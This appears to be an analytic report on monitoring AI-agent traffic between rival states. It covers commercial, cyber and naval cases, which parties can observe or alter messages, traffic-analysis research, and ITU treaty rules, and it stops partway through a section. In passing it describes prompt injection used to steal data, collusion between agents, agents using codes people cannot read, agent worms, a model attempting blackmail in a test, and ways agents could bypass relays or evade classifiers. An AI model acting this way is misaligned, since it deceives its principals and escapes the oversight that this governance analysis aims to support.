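# Monitoring communication between AI agents of rival states

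## What these channels are and why states might watch them

Monitoring communication between AI agents of rival states means observing what one country's AI systems and another's send each other when people take little or no part in the exchange. Such exchanges could take place in trade, cyber operations, diplomacy or a military encounter. Ideas about monitoring them come from telecommunications law, Cold War arms control and recent research on groups of AI systems. Companies already run agents that bargain, and armed forces are building machines that could meet a rival's, but arrangements for monitoring such contacts exist mostly as proposals or as lessons that might be drawn from older treaties.

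### The terms, with two invented cases

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and exchanging messages, with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes a system an agent. The system plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the result and starts again. In the agents the report studies, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) does the planning, and the surrounding software turns its text into actions. A self-driving car or a patrol drone that steers itself also runs such a loop, with or without a language model, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops does not.

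Suppose that a US shipping company wants a berth for a container ship at a Chinese state-owned port. The company's agent negotiates the arrival time, fee and order of unloading with the port's agent, and they settle within a minute, without anyone on either side following the exchange. A channel is any path by which two agents exchange information, in this case an internet connection. The endpoints are the computers on which the agents run, perhaps a rented server in the United States and a machine in the port's own data center. The content of a message is what it conveys, such as a berth number, a day or a price. Its metadata are the other facts about it, such as its sender, receiver, time and size. Encryption scrambles the content so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the agents encrypt their messages from end to end, a cable operator can tell that forty messages passed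 in a minute and may guess that somebody was bargaining, but cannot read the price.

An agent protocol is a published set of rules for how agents find each other, prove their identity and format their messages. It lets a shipping company's agent work with a port it has never dealt with. Agents that work in language don't need a special format for bargaining, because they can negotiate in plain English.

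The other invented case is harder to describe in these terms. Two rival navies each send an uncrewed patrol boat into disputed water, and the boats meet. Each has an encrypted radio link to its own headquarters, but the boats share no protocol and may never send each other a message. Each tracks the other by radar and camera, and changes course when the other does. Reid and colleagues take a broad view, in which any path through which one agent affects another links the two, so a sharp turn toward the other boat counts as a channel between them. That view seems right for this report, because a monitor who logged only messages could have no record of an encounter that ended in a collision.

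### Four kinds of contact

Commercial agents that trade or negotiate are the closest to everyday use. They cooperate because both sides want a deal, but they compete over its terms. The clearest demonstration with agents on both sides is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market that the AI company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Agents for 69 employees posted real belongings for sale, made offers and counteroffers, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without human intervention once the market opened. It was a pilot among colleagues, and one company had built every agent.

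Outside that office, most of the evidence concerns an agent at only one end of the channel. Alibaba's purchasing agent contacts several suppliers at once and negotiates around the clock within limits the buyer sets (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Air Freight News describes a freight agent that can renew contracts with carriers on its own authority, within approved limits. *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* (Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that has planned ships' berths at the port since November 2025, using vessel schedules, tides and other constraints, but does not negotiate. The shipping case therefore combines capabilities that exist separately, and connecting them may take a while. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms about practice in mid-2026, found that few had deliberately connected agents to each other even within one organization.

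Cyber agents that attack and defend networks are openly hostile to each other. They exchange probes, malicious code and countermeasures, and neither side wants the other to understand it. In a 2025 essay, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described how such an encounter could escalate. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get it in faster, and the defending agent learns that striking back protects its network better than sitting still. Each lesson makes the other more useful, so the escalation could continue until it causes damage outside the two networks. The essay cites no case of this happening between two states' agents.

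Government agents may one day draft or negotiate texts with agents from rival states. Their talks would be cooperative in form, but the states' interests would conflict. The models that governments are known to use today advise people instead. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the US military used Anthropic's model Claude during the raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the military run its model Grok in classified systems. Advisory models are still relevant here because a model that drafts a diplomat's reply already shapes what the other side receives.

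Uncrewed military systems that meet at sea or in the air mostly just observe each other, and an encounter can turn hostile without any message passing between them. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange between American and Chinese participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue, writes that the US Defense Department and China's People's Liberation Army are both actively developing platforms that incorporate AI models. It is hard to tell from outside how many of the drones now on patrol are steered by such models. Colin Kahl, the only American among the three people who replied to Sisson, calls it extremely difficult to distinguish by observation between a drone that carries AI software and one that does not. The evidence for uncrewed vehicles at sea is therefore stronger than the evidence that they carry AI models.

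### Why testing each agent is not enough

A state has reason to watch the channel even if it insists on well-tested agents. The SIPRI paper argues that two agents can each do what their users want and still cause harm when they interact, even without an attacker. Agents may fail to coordinate, as trading algorithms did in the flash crash of 2010. They may have conflicting goals, as in the cyber spiral. Or a large population of agents may behave in ways that no single agent does, much as an ant colony does things no ant can. According to the paper, developers' safeguards mostly cover one company's model at a time, and no framework requires or even enables laboratories to test how their agents behave with those of other laboratories. The paper proposes neutral test environments where models from different providers could interact, though two navies might be hard to persuade to take part.

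Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. The essay cites a stress test in which Claude attempted to blackmail company officials, but that was one agent misbehaving toward people, and testing that agent alone was enough to reveal it. *Project Deal* gives better support, though on a very small scale. Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. When a strong seller faced a weak buyer, the average price was $24.18, against $18.63 when both were strong. The price depended on the pairing, so examining the seller alone would not have revealed it. The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did.

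Most of the numbers on how AI models behave in crises come from questioning one model at a time. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan described one such study in *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, ahead of the May 2026 summit between the two presidents. It was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The researchers, working with Scale AI, gave seven US and Chinese models crisis scenarios with possible answers that included threatening and using nuclear weapons. The Chinese model DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10 percent of the time. DeepSeek and Qwen, also Chinese, chose the nuclear threat most often, at around 20 percent, and most often advised states to acquire nuclear weapons.

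The study followed a benchmark on conventional crises. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios and varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. According to the CSIS article, an earlier Qwen model picked the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time on that benchmark, but the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. Jensen and Atalan nonetheless warned mainly about China's models.

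The team's later figures do not support that very well. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising, asked every question five times with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek made the most threats, but ERNIE, which is also Chinese, chose nuclear options least often of all eight, and the team declines to attribute the differences to the developer's country. Every model nearly always answered no when asked whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. Different model versions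 and scenarios may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. Either way, monitors should not rely on the claim that Chinese models escalate.

In the newer benchmark, models often answered the same escalation question differently from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If agents in the field are similarly inconsistent, one threatening message gives a monitor poor evidence of what the government behind it intends, because the same agent with the same facts might have sent a milder one a moment later. Answers also varied with the country being advised. Jensen and colleagues found nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 percent when it was advising the United States, so the same model may behave differently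 for two rivals that both bought it.

Unlike that work, Kenneth Payne's study at King's College London had models respond to each other, as leaders of opposing states over many turns. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. This figure isn't directly comparable to the benchmark's 2 percent, because the scenarios differ and Payne's figure counts games in which a weapon was used at any point, while the benchmark counts single answers. But Jensen and colleagues, summarizing Payne's work, report that a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield, a pattern that comes from the interaction rather than from either model alone. Claude also never chose nuclear use in their benchmark, but a version of Claude did in Payne's games. These simulation results offer suggestive support for the SIPRI argument.

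### What monitoring could be for

States might want several things from a monitor, and the same equipment would not deliver all of them.

Monitoring to prevent escalation has to be fast. Someone has to notice a spiral between two cyber agents, or two patrol boats turning toward each other, while there is still time to act, and Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents can spread faster than a person can step in. The monitor might only need to notice that the pace had changed and let the two governments ask each other whether the cause was policy, a malfunction or interference by a third party.

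Tracing responsibility can wait until after an incident, but it needs a complete record. Suppose the port's agent promises one berth to two ships, and a cargo spoils. The shipping company will want to know whether the port's agent made an error, its own agent misread the offer, or someone altered a message on the way. Reid and colleagues call assigning such responsibility "attribution". They add that some failures emerge from the interaction, with no single agent at fault. In those cases, even a perfect log would show how the failure happened but not who should pay.

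A monitor would usually need to see the content of messages to detect espionage or collusion. The port's agent might get cargo lists from the shipping company's agent, perhaps by prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the other agent will read and obey). Or the two agents might agree on fees that suit them both and exclude other carriers. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists secret collusion that distorts markets among the risks of interacting agents, along with self-replicating "agent worms" that spread between applications. Some agents may also come to use codes that people cannot read. But a monitor with access to the content is also well placed to spy. Kahl argues more generally, in his reply to Sisson, that the transparency needed to check compliance can create security weaknesses and fears of espionage, which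 discourage states from reaching an agreement.

Verification, or checking compliance with a treaty, would require the parties to have promised something first. Kahl suggests a mutual pledge that a human must authorize any use of weapons, including by AI-enabled platforms, in routine encounters between US and Chinese forces. A state checking this pledge could easily monitor the wrong channel. In the case of the two patrol boats, messages between them would not reveal whether a person had authorized the use of weapons. Any evidence would be on each boat's encrypted link to its own headquarters, which a navy would be extremely reluctant to open to a rival.

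No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to provide for monitoring any of these channels. Xiao Qian, one of the Chinese contributors to the exchange with Sisson, writes that there is still no unified or binding international treaty governing AI technologies. The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The two countries did agree to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), but an incident channel carries messages between governments and does not observe their agents. Presidents Biden and Xi reached an understanding in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it included no means of checking compliance. General international law does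 apply. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* says that governments using agents must respect other states' sovereignty and prevent harm across borders, but that enforcement is weak and liability is unclear.

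## Who is placed to see the traffic

No treaty appoints a monitor for these channels, so the candidates are the organizations that already handle the messages, plus a few that two governments could add by agreement. What each can see depends mainly on where the messages are decrypted, and much less on their physical route. Suppose the US shipping company's agent offers the Chinese port's agent $18,000 for a berth on Tuesday. The company rents its server and its model from American firms, and the port runs everything in its own data center.

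### One offer, hop by hop

At each step of the negotiation, the agent's software sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, including the port's last reply. The model returns the next action, including the text of any offer. Encryption protects these messages from outsiders, but the developer's servers decrypt them because the model works on readable text. The developer can therefore follow both sides of the negotiation without intercepting the link between the two agents. It could also alter the offers by changing the model or adding instructions that the customer doesn't see. The US government can compel an American developer to hand over the data it holds, though the developer's contracts may limit how much it keeps.

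The shipping company runs the agent's software, which puts the model's text into the format of an agent protocol and sends it. In that software, the offer is in plain text alongside information the port never receives, such as the highest fee the company would pay. *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, part of the documentation for the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, describes agents as typically "opaque", meaning that they don't share memory or tools. The port's log could record what the shipping agent offered but not why. The company can read, log, edit or hold back anything its agent sends, and it is also subject to US law.

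A company can lose track of its own agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on agents that employees run without permission, notes that detection software installed on a computer cannot reach agents that run inside virtual machines or entirely in the cloud.

The cloud host owns the computer that the agent runs on and could in principle inspect its memory, but it routinely records little about what the agent does. According to AWS's *Observe your agent applications on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability*, Amazon's service for hosting agents provides metrics such as the number and duration of sessions, the amount of text processed and the error rate. Customers must add code to get a fuller trace of what the agent did. After a dispute, the host's default records might show that the agent ran for fifty seconds without an error, but not what it promised.

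A host sees much more if the customer sends its traffic through an agent gateway, a checkpoint for everything that an organization's agents send or receive. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes one that decrypts the traffic, logs the interaction and routes the traffic onward. By default it blocks agents and tools that the customer hasn't registered, and an optional service screens messages for leaked data and planted instructions. The gateway can read details of a request, such as which tool an agent is calling, only if the traffic uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. It can't do this for A2A traffic, so a rule that blocked offers above a certain fee would need custom software.

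A2A relies on TLS (Transport Layer Security, the web's standard encryption), so the offer is encrypted when it leaves the data center. The American carrier that transmits it can see the network addresses at both ends and the size and timing of each data packet. The carrier can't read the price, and TLS lets the receiver detect any change to it, but the carrier can delay, drop or reroute the packets.

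At the coast, a landing station passes the signal into a submarine cable. Groups of carriers own many of these cables. The Trans-Pacific Express, for example, links Oregon to China and belongs to a group that includes Verizon and Chinese state-owned carriers. Each station is subject to the law of the country it is in, so rival states can control the two ends of one cable. Whoever runs a station can split off part of the light and copy everything in it, but the copy is still encrypted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described British intelligence copying traffic this way on a large scale.

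If the cable lands in Japan on the way, a Japanese carrier also handles the traffic and Japanese law applies to it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that the physical route determines which legal frameworks apply to data in transit, wherever the computers at either end are. The shipping company would normally have no say in the route and might never learn it.

A state-owned carrier takes over on the Chinese side. It sees what the American carrier saw, and the Chinese government can compel it to cooperate. The packets then reach the port's data center, where a server decrypts them and passes the offer to the port's agent. The port can read, log or falsify its own copy, and only the Chinese government can readily force it to produce that copy.

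### What encryption leaves visible

Carriers see mostly metadata because a network needs a message's address to deliver it, but not its content. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, calls the record of which agent contacts which, when and how often the "communication graph", and points out that encrypting the content does not hide it. The graph is revealing when agents and tools advertise what they do. In Dangol's example, an agent looks up a sanctions-screening agent, then calls services for payment settlement and contract review, so someone is evidently putting together a cross-border deal. Whoever runs the registry where agents look each other up may learn this before any carrier does.

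Some metadata is becoming harder to see. TLS connections have usually begun by sending the server's name unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard that encrypts the name, so an observer can see which provider a client is contacting but not which of the provider's sites. Network addresses and unencrypted DNS lookups can still reveal the server. A port with its own data center and addresses would gain little from the standard, but an agent behind a large shared provider could be hard to distinguish from the provider's other customers.

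An observer can also learn from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Models usually send an answer in small pieces as they generate it, and the sizes of the pieces and the gaps between them vary with the model and the subject. *Whisper Leak* (2025) used these patterns to pick out encrypted conversations on a chosen sensitive topic. Batching the pieces or adding dummy packets reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27 percent of an assistant's responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53 percent. *ANT* (2026), a dataset for auditing agents without reading their messages, records bursts of traffic near the start of each step an agent takes. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) introduced AgentPrint, a method for identifying which agent produced a stretch of traffic.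 It scored 0.866 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

The broadest test so far comes from Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They told ten models apart with 97.7 percent accuracy. When teams of agents carried out ten kinds of task, including bargaining, they identified the task with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5 or 78 percent, depending on how the team was organized.

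These figures are only a limited guide to what an observer could learn from a submarine cable. The observer in the experiment saw traffic between the agents and their models, but not what the agents sent each other. In the shipping case, the company's agent and its model may both be in the United States, so that traffic need never cross the Pacific. The classifier also chose from a fixed list of tasks after training on labeled examples of each. When Pouryousef and colleagues tested it on teams organized differently from those in its training data, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent. That is still far above chance, but a state could also reorganize its agents to hide what they are doing.

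Dangol's experiments are closer to the shipping case because they used A2A traffic between agents. A classifier identified the type of task at six times the rate of chance, and could do so from the opening of an exchange, but it failed on workflows with a structure it had not been trained on. Ordinary traffic between a company's internal programs was at least as revealing. A full set of defenses reduced the classifier's accuracy toward chance but used more bandwidth.

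All this makes traffic analysis more useful between states that want it to work. They could supply labeled samples of normal traffic so that a carrier could flag changes in pattern or pace, which might be enough to catch two agents in a spiral. Traffic analysis is weak evidence against a state that is hiding something. It can also be abused. In Dangol's test setup, an observer with only metadata recognized a deal from its opening, launched a competing action and won nearly every contested round. A carrier that favored one shipping line might use the same method to help it get berths.

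### Choosing a monitor

While customers rent a developer's model, the developer seems the natural choice among those who can read content, since one company could watch the agents of thousands of customers. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can download them and run the model on private computers. Pouryousef and colleagues ran their teams of agents on a copy of Meta's Llama on their own server, so the traffic did not pass through Meta. If the port does the same, there will be no developer to ask for the traffic. An outside observer won't see the traffic between agent and model either, which gave those researchers their results, because it never leaves the building.

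The two deploying companies see all the traffic, but each has a stake in the outcome. They may be useful as monitors mainly because each holds a copy of the same conversation, so a forger would have to alter both. Comparing the copies requires both companies to disclose them, which in practice means both governments have to agree.

They could instead agree to send the traffic through a relay. If the relay only forwards encrypted messages, it sees who contacts whom and when. Dangol describes SLIM, an existing way of carrying A2A messages that encrypts them end to end so that no intermediary can read them. If the relay decrypts messages, as Google's gateway does, it can check them for collusion or planted instructions and stop a message before it arrives. It could also alter messages, and it would collect both countries' negotiations in one place, making it an attractive target for spies. Either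 way, a relay sees only what the agents send through it, so each state would have to stop its own agents from bypassing it, and the other state would have to believe that it had.

A few companies are already in something like this position. Dangol found 1,424 publicly listed MCP endpoints and traced who hosts them. Cloudflare handled traffic for 42 percent, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together handled it for 75 percent. A provider that terminates the TLS connection itself can read the content. The count covers a fast-changing public list, mostly of services that agents use as tools, and leaves out private links between a shipping company and a port. Still, it suggests that the most convenient relays would be American, and China would be unlikely to accept them as neutral.

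Intelligence services can copy traffic from a cable without anyone's agreement, or get around the encryption by breaking into an endpoint, where they could also alter messages. What they learn is hard to use in a joint inquiry, because showing the evidence would reveal how they got it, and the other side could call it a forgery. With two cyber agents, the problem could be worse, because the defending agent might treat the monitor's break-in as another attack.

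A neutral state could host the relay under its own law, but its neutrality would not guarantee the relay's independence. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Customers who chose a Swiss supplier for its neutrality exposed their messages to one side of the Cold War. Both rivals would need some way to inspect the software of a relay in Geneva and check who owns it.

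An advantage of an international body is that staff from both countries could work in the same room. But it would have to place its servers on some state's territory, and it would depend on its members for data. The ITU, a UN agency, sets technical standards but does not carry the world's traffic. For commercial agents, the least ambitious arrangement is probably also the most realistic. Carriers would monitor the pace of traffic, and the companies would store the content in case both governments later need it.

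### Hosting in third countries

The port might run its agent abroad, on servers in Malaysia rented from an American cloud company. Malaysia can claim jurisdiction because the data center is on its territory, and the United States can because the operator is American. China also has a claim because the data belong to a Chinese customer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes such overlapping claims and notes that both the United States and China have laws requiring their companies to give the government data stored abroad. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) cites a similar warning from the Canadian government that foreign laws may apply to cloud data wherever the servers are.

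To estimate how common this is, Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Chinese companies operated 8 percent, which accounted for 5 percent of the investment. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. They also think they undercounted the Chinese share. It seems safe to conclude that American operators have a wide reach, but the size of the gap between them and Chinese operators is uncertain. Even when a state has a legal claim, its control depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the state can enforce its order.

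A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 also reaches foreign hosts through their chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who ships advanced AI chips covered by US export law needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center, "wherever located", that supplies significant computing power to companies based in Macau, China or any other country under a US arms embargo. If a data center starts supplying such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a license then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that data centers already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Operators of any nationality need a license to serve such customers. The rule also requires a license to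 send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, whoever the customers are, but it exempts companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States from this second requirement if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian host therefore faces a license requirement that an American host in Malaysia can avoid.

The rule shows how far one state can reach, but it would be of little help in monitoring the berth negotiation. It applies above a total processing performance of 12,000,000, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips at just under 16,000 each, and an agent that bargains over berths needs a tiny fraction of that. The rule also concerns who uses the computing power, and gives no one access to messages. Most relevant here, it requires hosts and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including their indirect owners, so a large host should know which of its customers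 are Chinese. The US government could try to make logging a condition of a license, but a Chinese customer would then have a strong reason to move its agent elsewhere.

### The patrol boats

An encrypted radio link connects each patrol boat to its headquarters, and no carrier or cloud company carries traffic between the two boats. The radio signal spreads, so the rival boat can pick it up without anyone's cooperation, as can nearby ships, aircraft, satellites and a third country's coast station. They can measure its frequency, strength and timing, and can often work out where it came from, but they can't read the orders. Narrow beams and short, weak transmissions make even the metadata hard to collect. Outsiders can't rewrite a properly encrypted order unnoticed, but they can jam the link, or mislead the boat with false satellite-navigation signals without interfering with the link.

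The radio signal is a small part of the encounter, since the boats mostly respond to each other's movements, which any ship close enough to track both on radar can record. A burst of radio traffic just before a sharp turn might suggest that someone ashore ordered it. Silence would suggest that the boat acted autonomously or was following orders received an hour earlier. Such evidence is almost useless for proving that a state is keeping a pledge to have humans authorize any use of weapons.

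The complete record, including sensor data, software decisions and orders, exists only on the boats and at the two headquarters. Each navy controls its own records, and neither government can compel the other's navy to produce them. If a navy rents a commercial satellite link, the operator can see metadata. It can also refuse service, as Elon Musk did in 2022 when Ukraine asked to use Starlink near Crimea for an attack with sea drones. A navy that expects to meet a rival therefore has good reason not to depend on such a link.

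| Observer | Visible data | Legal master | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying company | All content that its agent sends and receives, plus its private instructions | Its home state | Has a stake in the outcome and can edit its log |
| Model developer | Everything the agent sends to a rented model | Its home state | Sees nothing when customers run open-weight models themselves |
| Cloud host | Usage metrics by default; content if it runs a gateway | The state where the servers stand and the operator's home state | Routine records leave out what the agents agreed |
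| Carrier or landing station | Addresses, sizes and times | The state where the equipment stands | Can only guess at content |
| Agreed relay | Metadata if it forwards sealed messages; content if it decrypts them | The state that hosts it | Agents can go around it |
| Intelligence service | Metadata from cables; content from an endpoint it has broken into | Its own government | Can't show its evidence without exposing its methods |
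| Neutral state | Whatever both sides route through it | Its own law | One side may secretly control the operator |
| International body | Whatever member states send it | Its founding treaty and agreement with its host state | Depends on the states it monitors |
| Navy operating a patrol boat | Orders, sensor data and software decisions | Its own government | Won't open its records to a rival |
| Ships, aircraft and satellites near the boats | Movements, and the timing and direction of radio signals | The state that operates them | Can't tell whether a person gave the order |

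## What telecommunications treaties allow a state to log or cut

No telecommunications treaty mentions AI agents, but the main one, the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), covers most of their messages. The ITU has 194 member states, including the United States and China, and its present Constitution took effect in 1994. The Constitution defines telecommunication as any transmission of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. This definition covers a message regardless of who sends it or whether anyone can read it, so it includes the shipping agent's $18,000 offer and would include a code that two agents had worked out for themselves. It doesn't cover a patrol boat's sharp turn, because the boat transmits nothing by turning.

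In several relevant articles, member states promise to carry or protect each other's messages but reserve the right to make exceptions. The treaty therefore permits a great deal of monitoring but requires hardly any.

### Stopping messages and suspending services

Under Article 34, a state may stop a private telegram that "may appear dangerous to the security of the State", or that seems contrary to its laws, public order or decency. It must immediately notify the office where the telegram originated, unless the notice itself might endanger security. The state may also cut off "any other private telecommunications" on the same grounds, and the article doesn't require notice when it does. The state must use both powers in accordance with its national law.

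An agent's offer is more naturally read as one of the other telecommunications than as a telegram, because the internet has no office of origin to notify. An offer in plain English that ends up in the port's log comes close to being a telegram, though. A telegram is written matter sent by telegraphy, which means telecommunication that the receiver is supposed to record as a document that can be filed and consulted. Under the more natural reading, the US government could block the offer without explanation, and the shipping company's agent might see only that the port had stopped answering.

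Article 34 applies to private traffic. An annex lists whose messages count as government telecommunications: heads of state and government, ministers, commanders-in-chief, diplomats and consuls, senior UN bodies, and anyone replying to them. The port belongs to the Chinese state but isn't on the list, so its messages count as private and either government may cut them off.

Article 35 gives states a broader power with a firmer condition. A state may suspend international service entirely, or only with certain countries or for "certain kinds of correspondence", whether outgoing, incoming or in transit. The state needs no particular grounds, but it must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General. The United States could suspend agent traffic with Chinese ports, and Japan could suspend agent traffic that crosses a Japanese landing station. It is debatable whether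 agent traffic counts as a "kind of correspondence", and carriers would have to identify that traffic before suspending it, which is hard when the content is encrypted.

The notice may be the article's most useful requirement. If two countries' agents suddenly lost contact, each government might suspect an attack, but with a notice they would know that a state had chosen to cut the connection. The article doesn't require that state to give reasons, set an end date or ask for approval.

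The ITU Constitution gives little help to a company whose communications are logged or cut. Under Article 36, member states accept no responsibility toward users of international services, particularly for damages, so the shipping company could not use the Constitution to claim for cargo that spoiled while the line was down. Article 33 promises all users in each category the same services and safeguards, without preference. If a carrier studied one shipping line's traffic to help another get berths, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 33, but only a state could raise the matter at the ITU.

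Neither power to cut communications applies well to the patrol boats. The Constitution defines an international service as one between stations that are in, or belong to, different countries. Each boat and its headquarters belong to the same navy, and no foreign carrier handles the signal between them. A rival that wants to cut the link has to jam it, which makes the rules on radio relevant.

### Secrecy and its exception

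In Article 37, member states agree to take "all possible measures", compatible with the system in use, to keep international correspondence secret. But they reserve the right to pass it to the competent authorities to apply their national laws or to carry out international conventions they have joined.

In the berth negotiation, the exception for national law covers nearly everything a government might want to do on its own territory. The United States and China could each pass a law requiring their own carriers to log traffic between agents, and neither would breach Article 37 by handing the logs to investigators. The exception wouldn't cover a carrier passing an offer to a rival shipping line, since a competitor isn't an authority enforcing a law.

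The promise may not cover the traffic between the shipping agent and its model, which is the fullest record of the negotiation. If both run in the United States, that traffic is hard to call international correspondence, even though it contains every offer from the Chinese side.

Article 37 also leaves open whether "correspondence" includes metadata. A state could therefore argue that it may freely share addresses and timings, and metadata is most of what carriers can see. Encryption is an obvious way to keep a message secret, but nothing in the article obliges a state to allow it. The article's promise of secrecy also did not prevent the cable tapping described in Edward Snowden's documents.

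The exception for conventions would allow the United States and China to exchange intercepted messages under a treaty on monitoring agents, without amending the ITU Constitution. The text doesn't specify whether the "competent authorities" must be a state's own or could be a joint body, so the new treaty would have to settle that.

In the patrol boat example, the promise probably doesn't cover a navy's link with its own vessel. The rival is allowed to record any signals that reach its antennas and doesn't have to give anyone a copy.

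### Side agreements and military radio

Two governments that wanted to go further could use Article 42, which lets members make special arrangements, or authorize companies to make them, on matters that "do not concern Member States in general". The main condition is that the arrangement must not cause harmful radio interference or technical harm to other members' services. A shared log of berth negotiations would easily meet this condition, and so would a relay in Geneva that didn't disrupt anyone else's traffic. A relay that also carried Malaysian or Japanese messages might be harder to defend as a matter between two states.

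The two navies could agree on a frequency and a simple format for each patrol boat to announce an intended turn. Article 42 would permit this agreement but gives neither navy a reason to make it.

The ITU has little to offer on military encounters because Article 48 of its Constitution lets members retain "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". These installations must follow certain rules only "so far as possible", including those on distress calls, harmful interference and the choice of frequencies. A navy therefore has no duty under the Constitution to record its orders to a drone, disclose them or send them in a form others can read.

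This freedom also makes the rule against jamming less clear. Article 45 forbids stations of any kind to cause harmful interference to other members' radio services, and the definition of harmful interference includes any interference that endangers radio navigation. Jamming a boat's satellite navigation would seem to meet that definition. A navy could reply that its jammer is a military installation and that it had observed the rule so far as possible. That argument is weak if passing merchant ships also lose their signal, but rather stronger if only the rival boat does.

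The distress rules come closest to governing how a military machine treats a message from a rival. Article 46 obliges radio stations to accept distress calls with absolute priority, wherever they come from, to reply and to take any action needed. It makes no exception for an uncrewed boat that has a radio but nobody aboard to answer it. A sensible navy would at least have the boat forward the call to shore. Article 47 commits members to prevent false identification signals, which would matter if a patrol boat posed as a fishing vessel. But Article 48 doesn't list that commitment among the rules that military radio should try to follow.

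A navy that rents a commercial satellite link gives up part of its protection because the satellite isn't a military installation. A government with authority over the operator could try to suspend the service under Article 35.

### Why the ITU could not act as the monitor

If the United States blocked the port's traffic and China objected, Article 56 would let them settle the dispute by negotiation, through diplomats, under another treaty or by any other method they both accept. If they used none of these, either could turn to arbitration under the ITU's companion treaty, the Convention. A separate protocol makes settlement compulsory, but only between states that have joined it. These procedures cover only the meaning and application of the ITU's own treaties, so an arbitrator could consider whether the United States should have sent a notice, but not whether the port's agent had promised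 the same berth twice. Two cyber agents could also do a lot of damage before anyone appointed an arbitrator.

The ITU has no inspectors to send to the port's data center or to a naval base, and it carries no traffic, so it has no content to examine. Under Article 39 of its Constitution, members agree to inform each other of infringements, so the ITU depends on states to report the facts. A state that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote, but no comparable penalty applies to a state that cuts a cable service without notice.

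The ITU's strongest body for settling disputes, the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, has no role in judging what AI agents tell each other. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, describes the board as interpreting binding treaty law and settling disputes over airwaves and space. Its decisions affect billions of dollars of commercial and security infrastructure. The board could be relevant if one side's drones persistently interfered with the other's civilian satellites.

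### The Regulations that split in 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty that ITU members adopted in Melbourne in 1988, contain more detailed rules, mainly on how carriers route traffic, cooperate and settle accounts. They also require a state that suspends service to notify the Secretary-General when normal service returns, which companies would want to know if the suspension had stopped their agents from negotiating.

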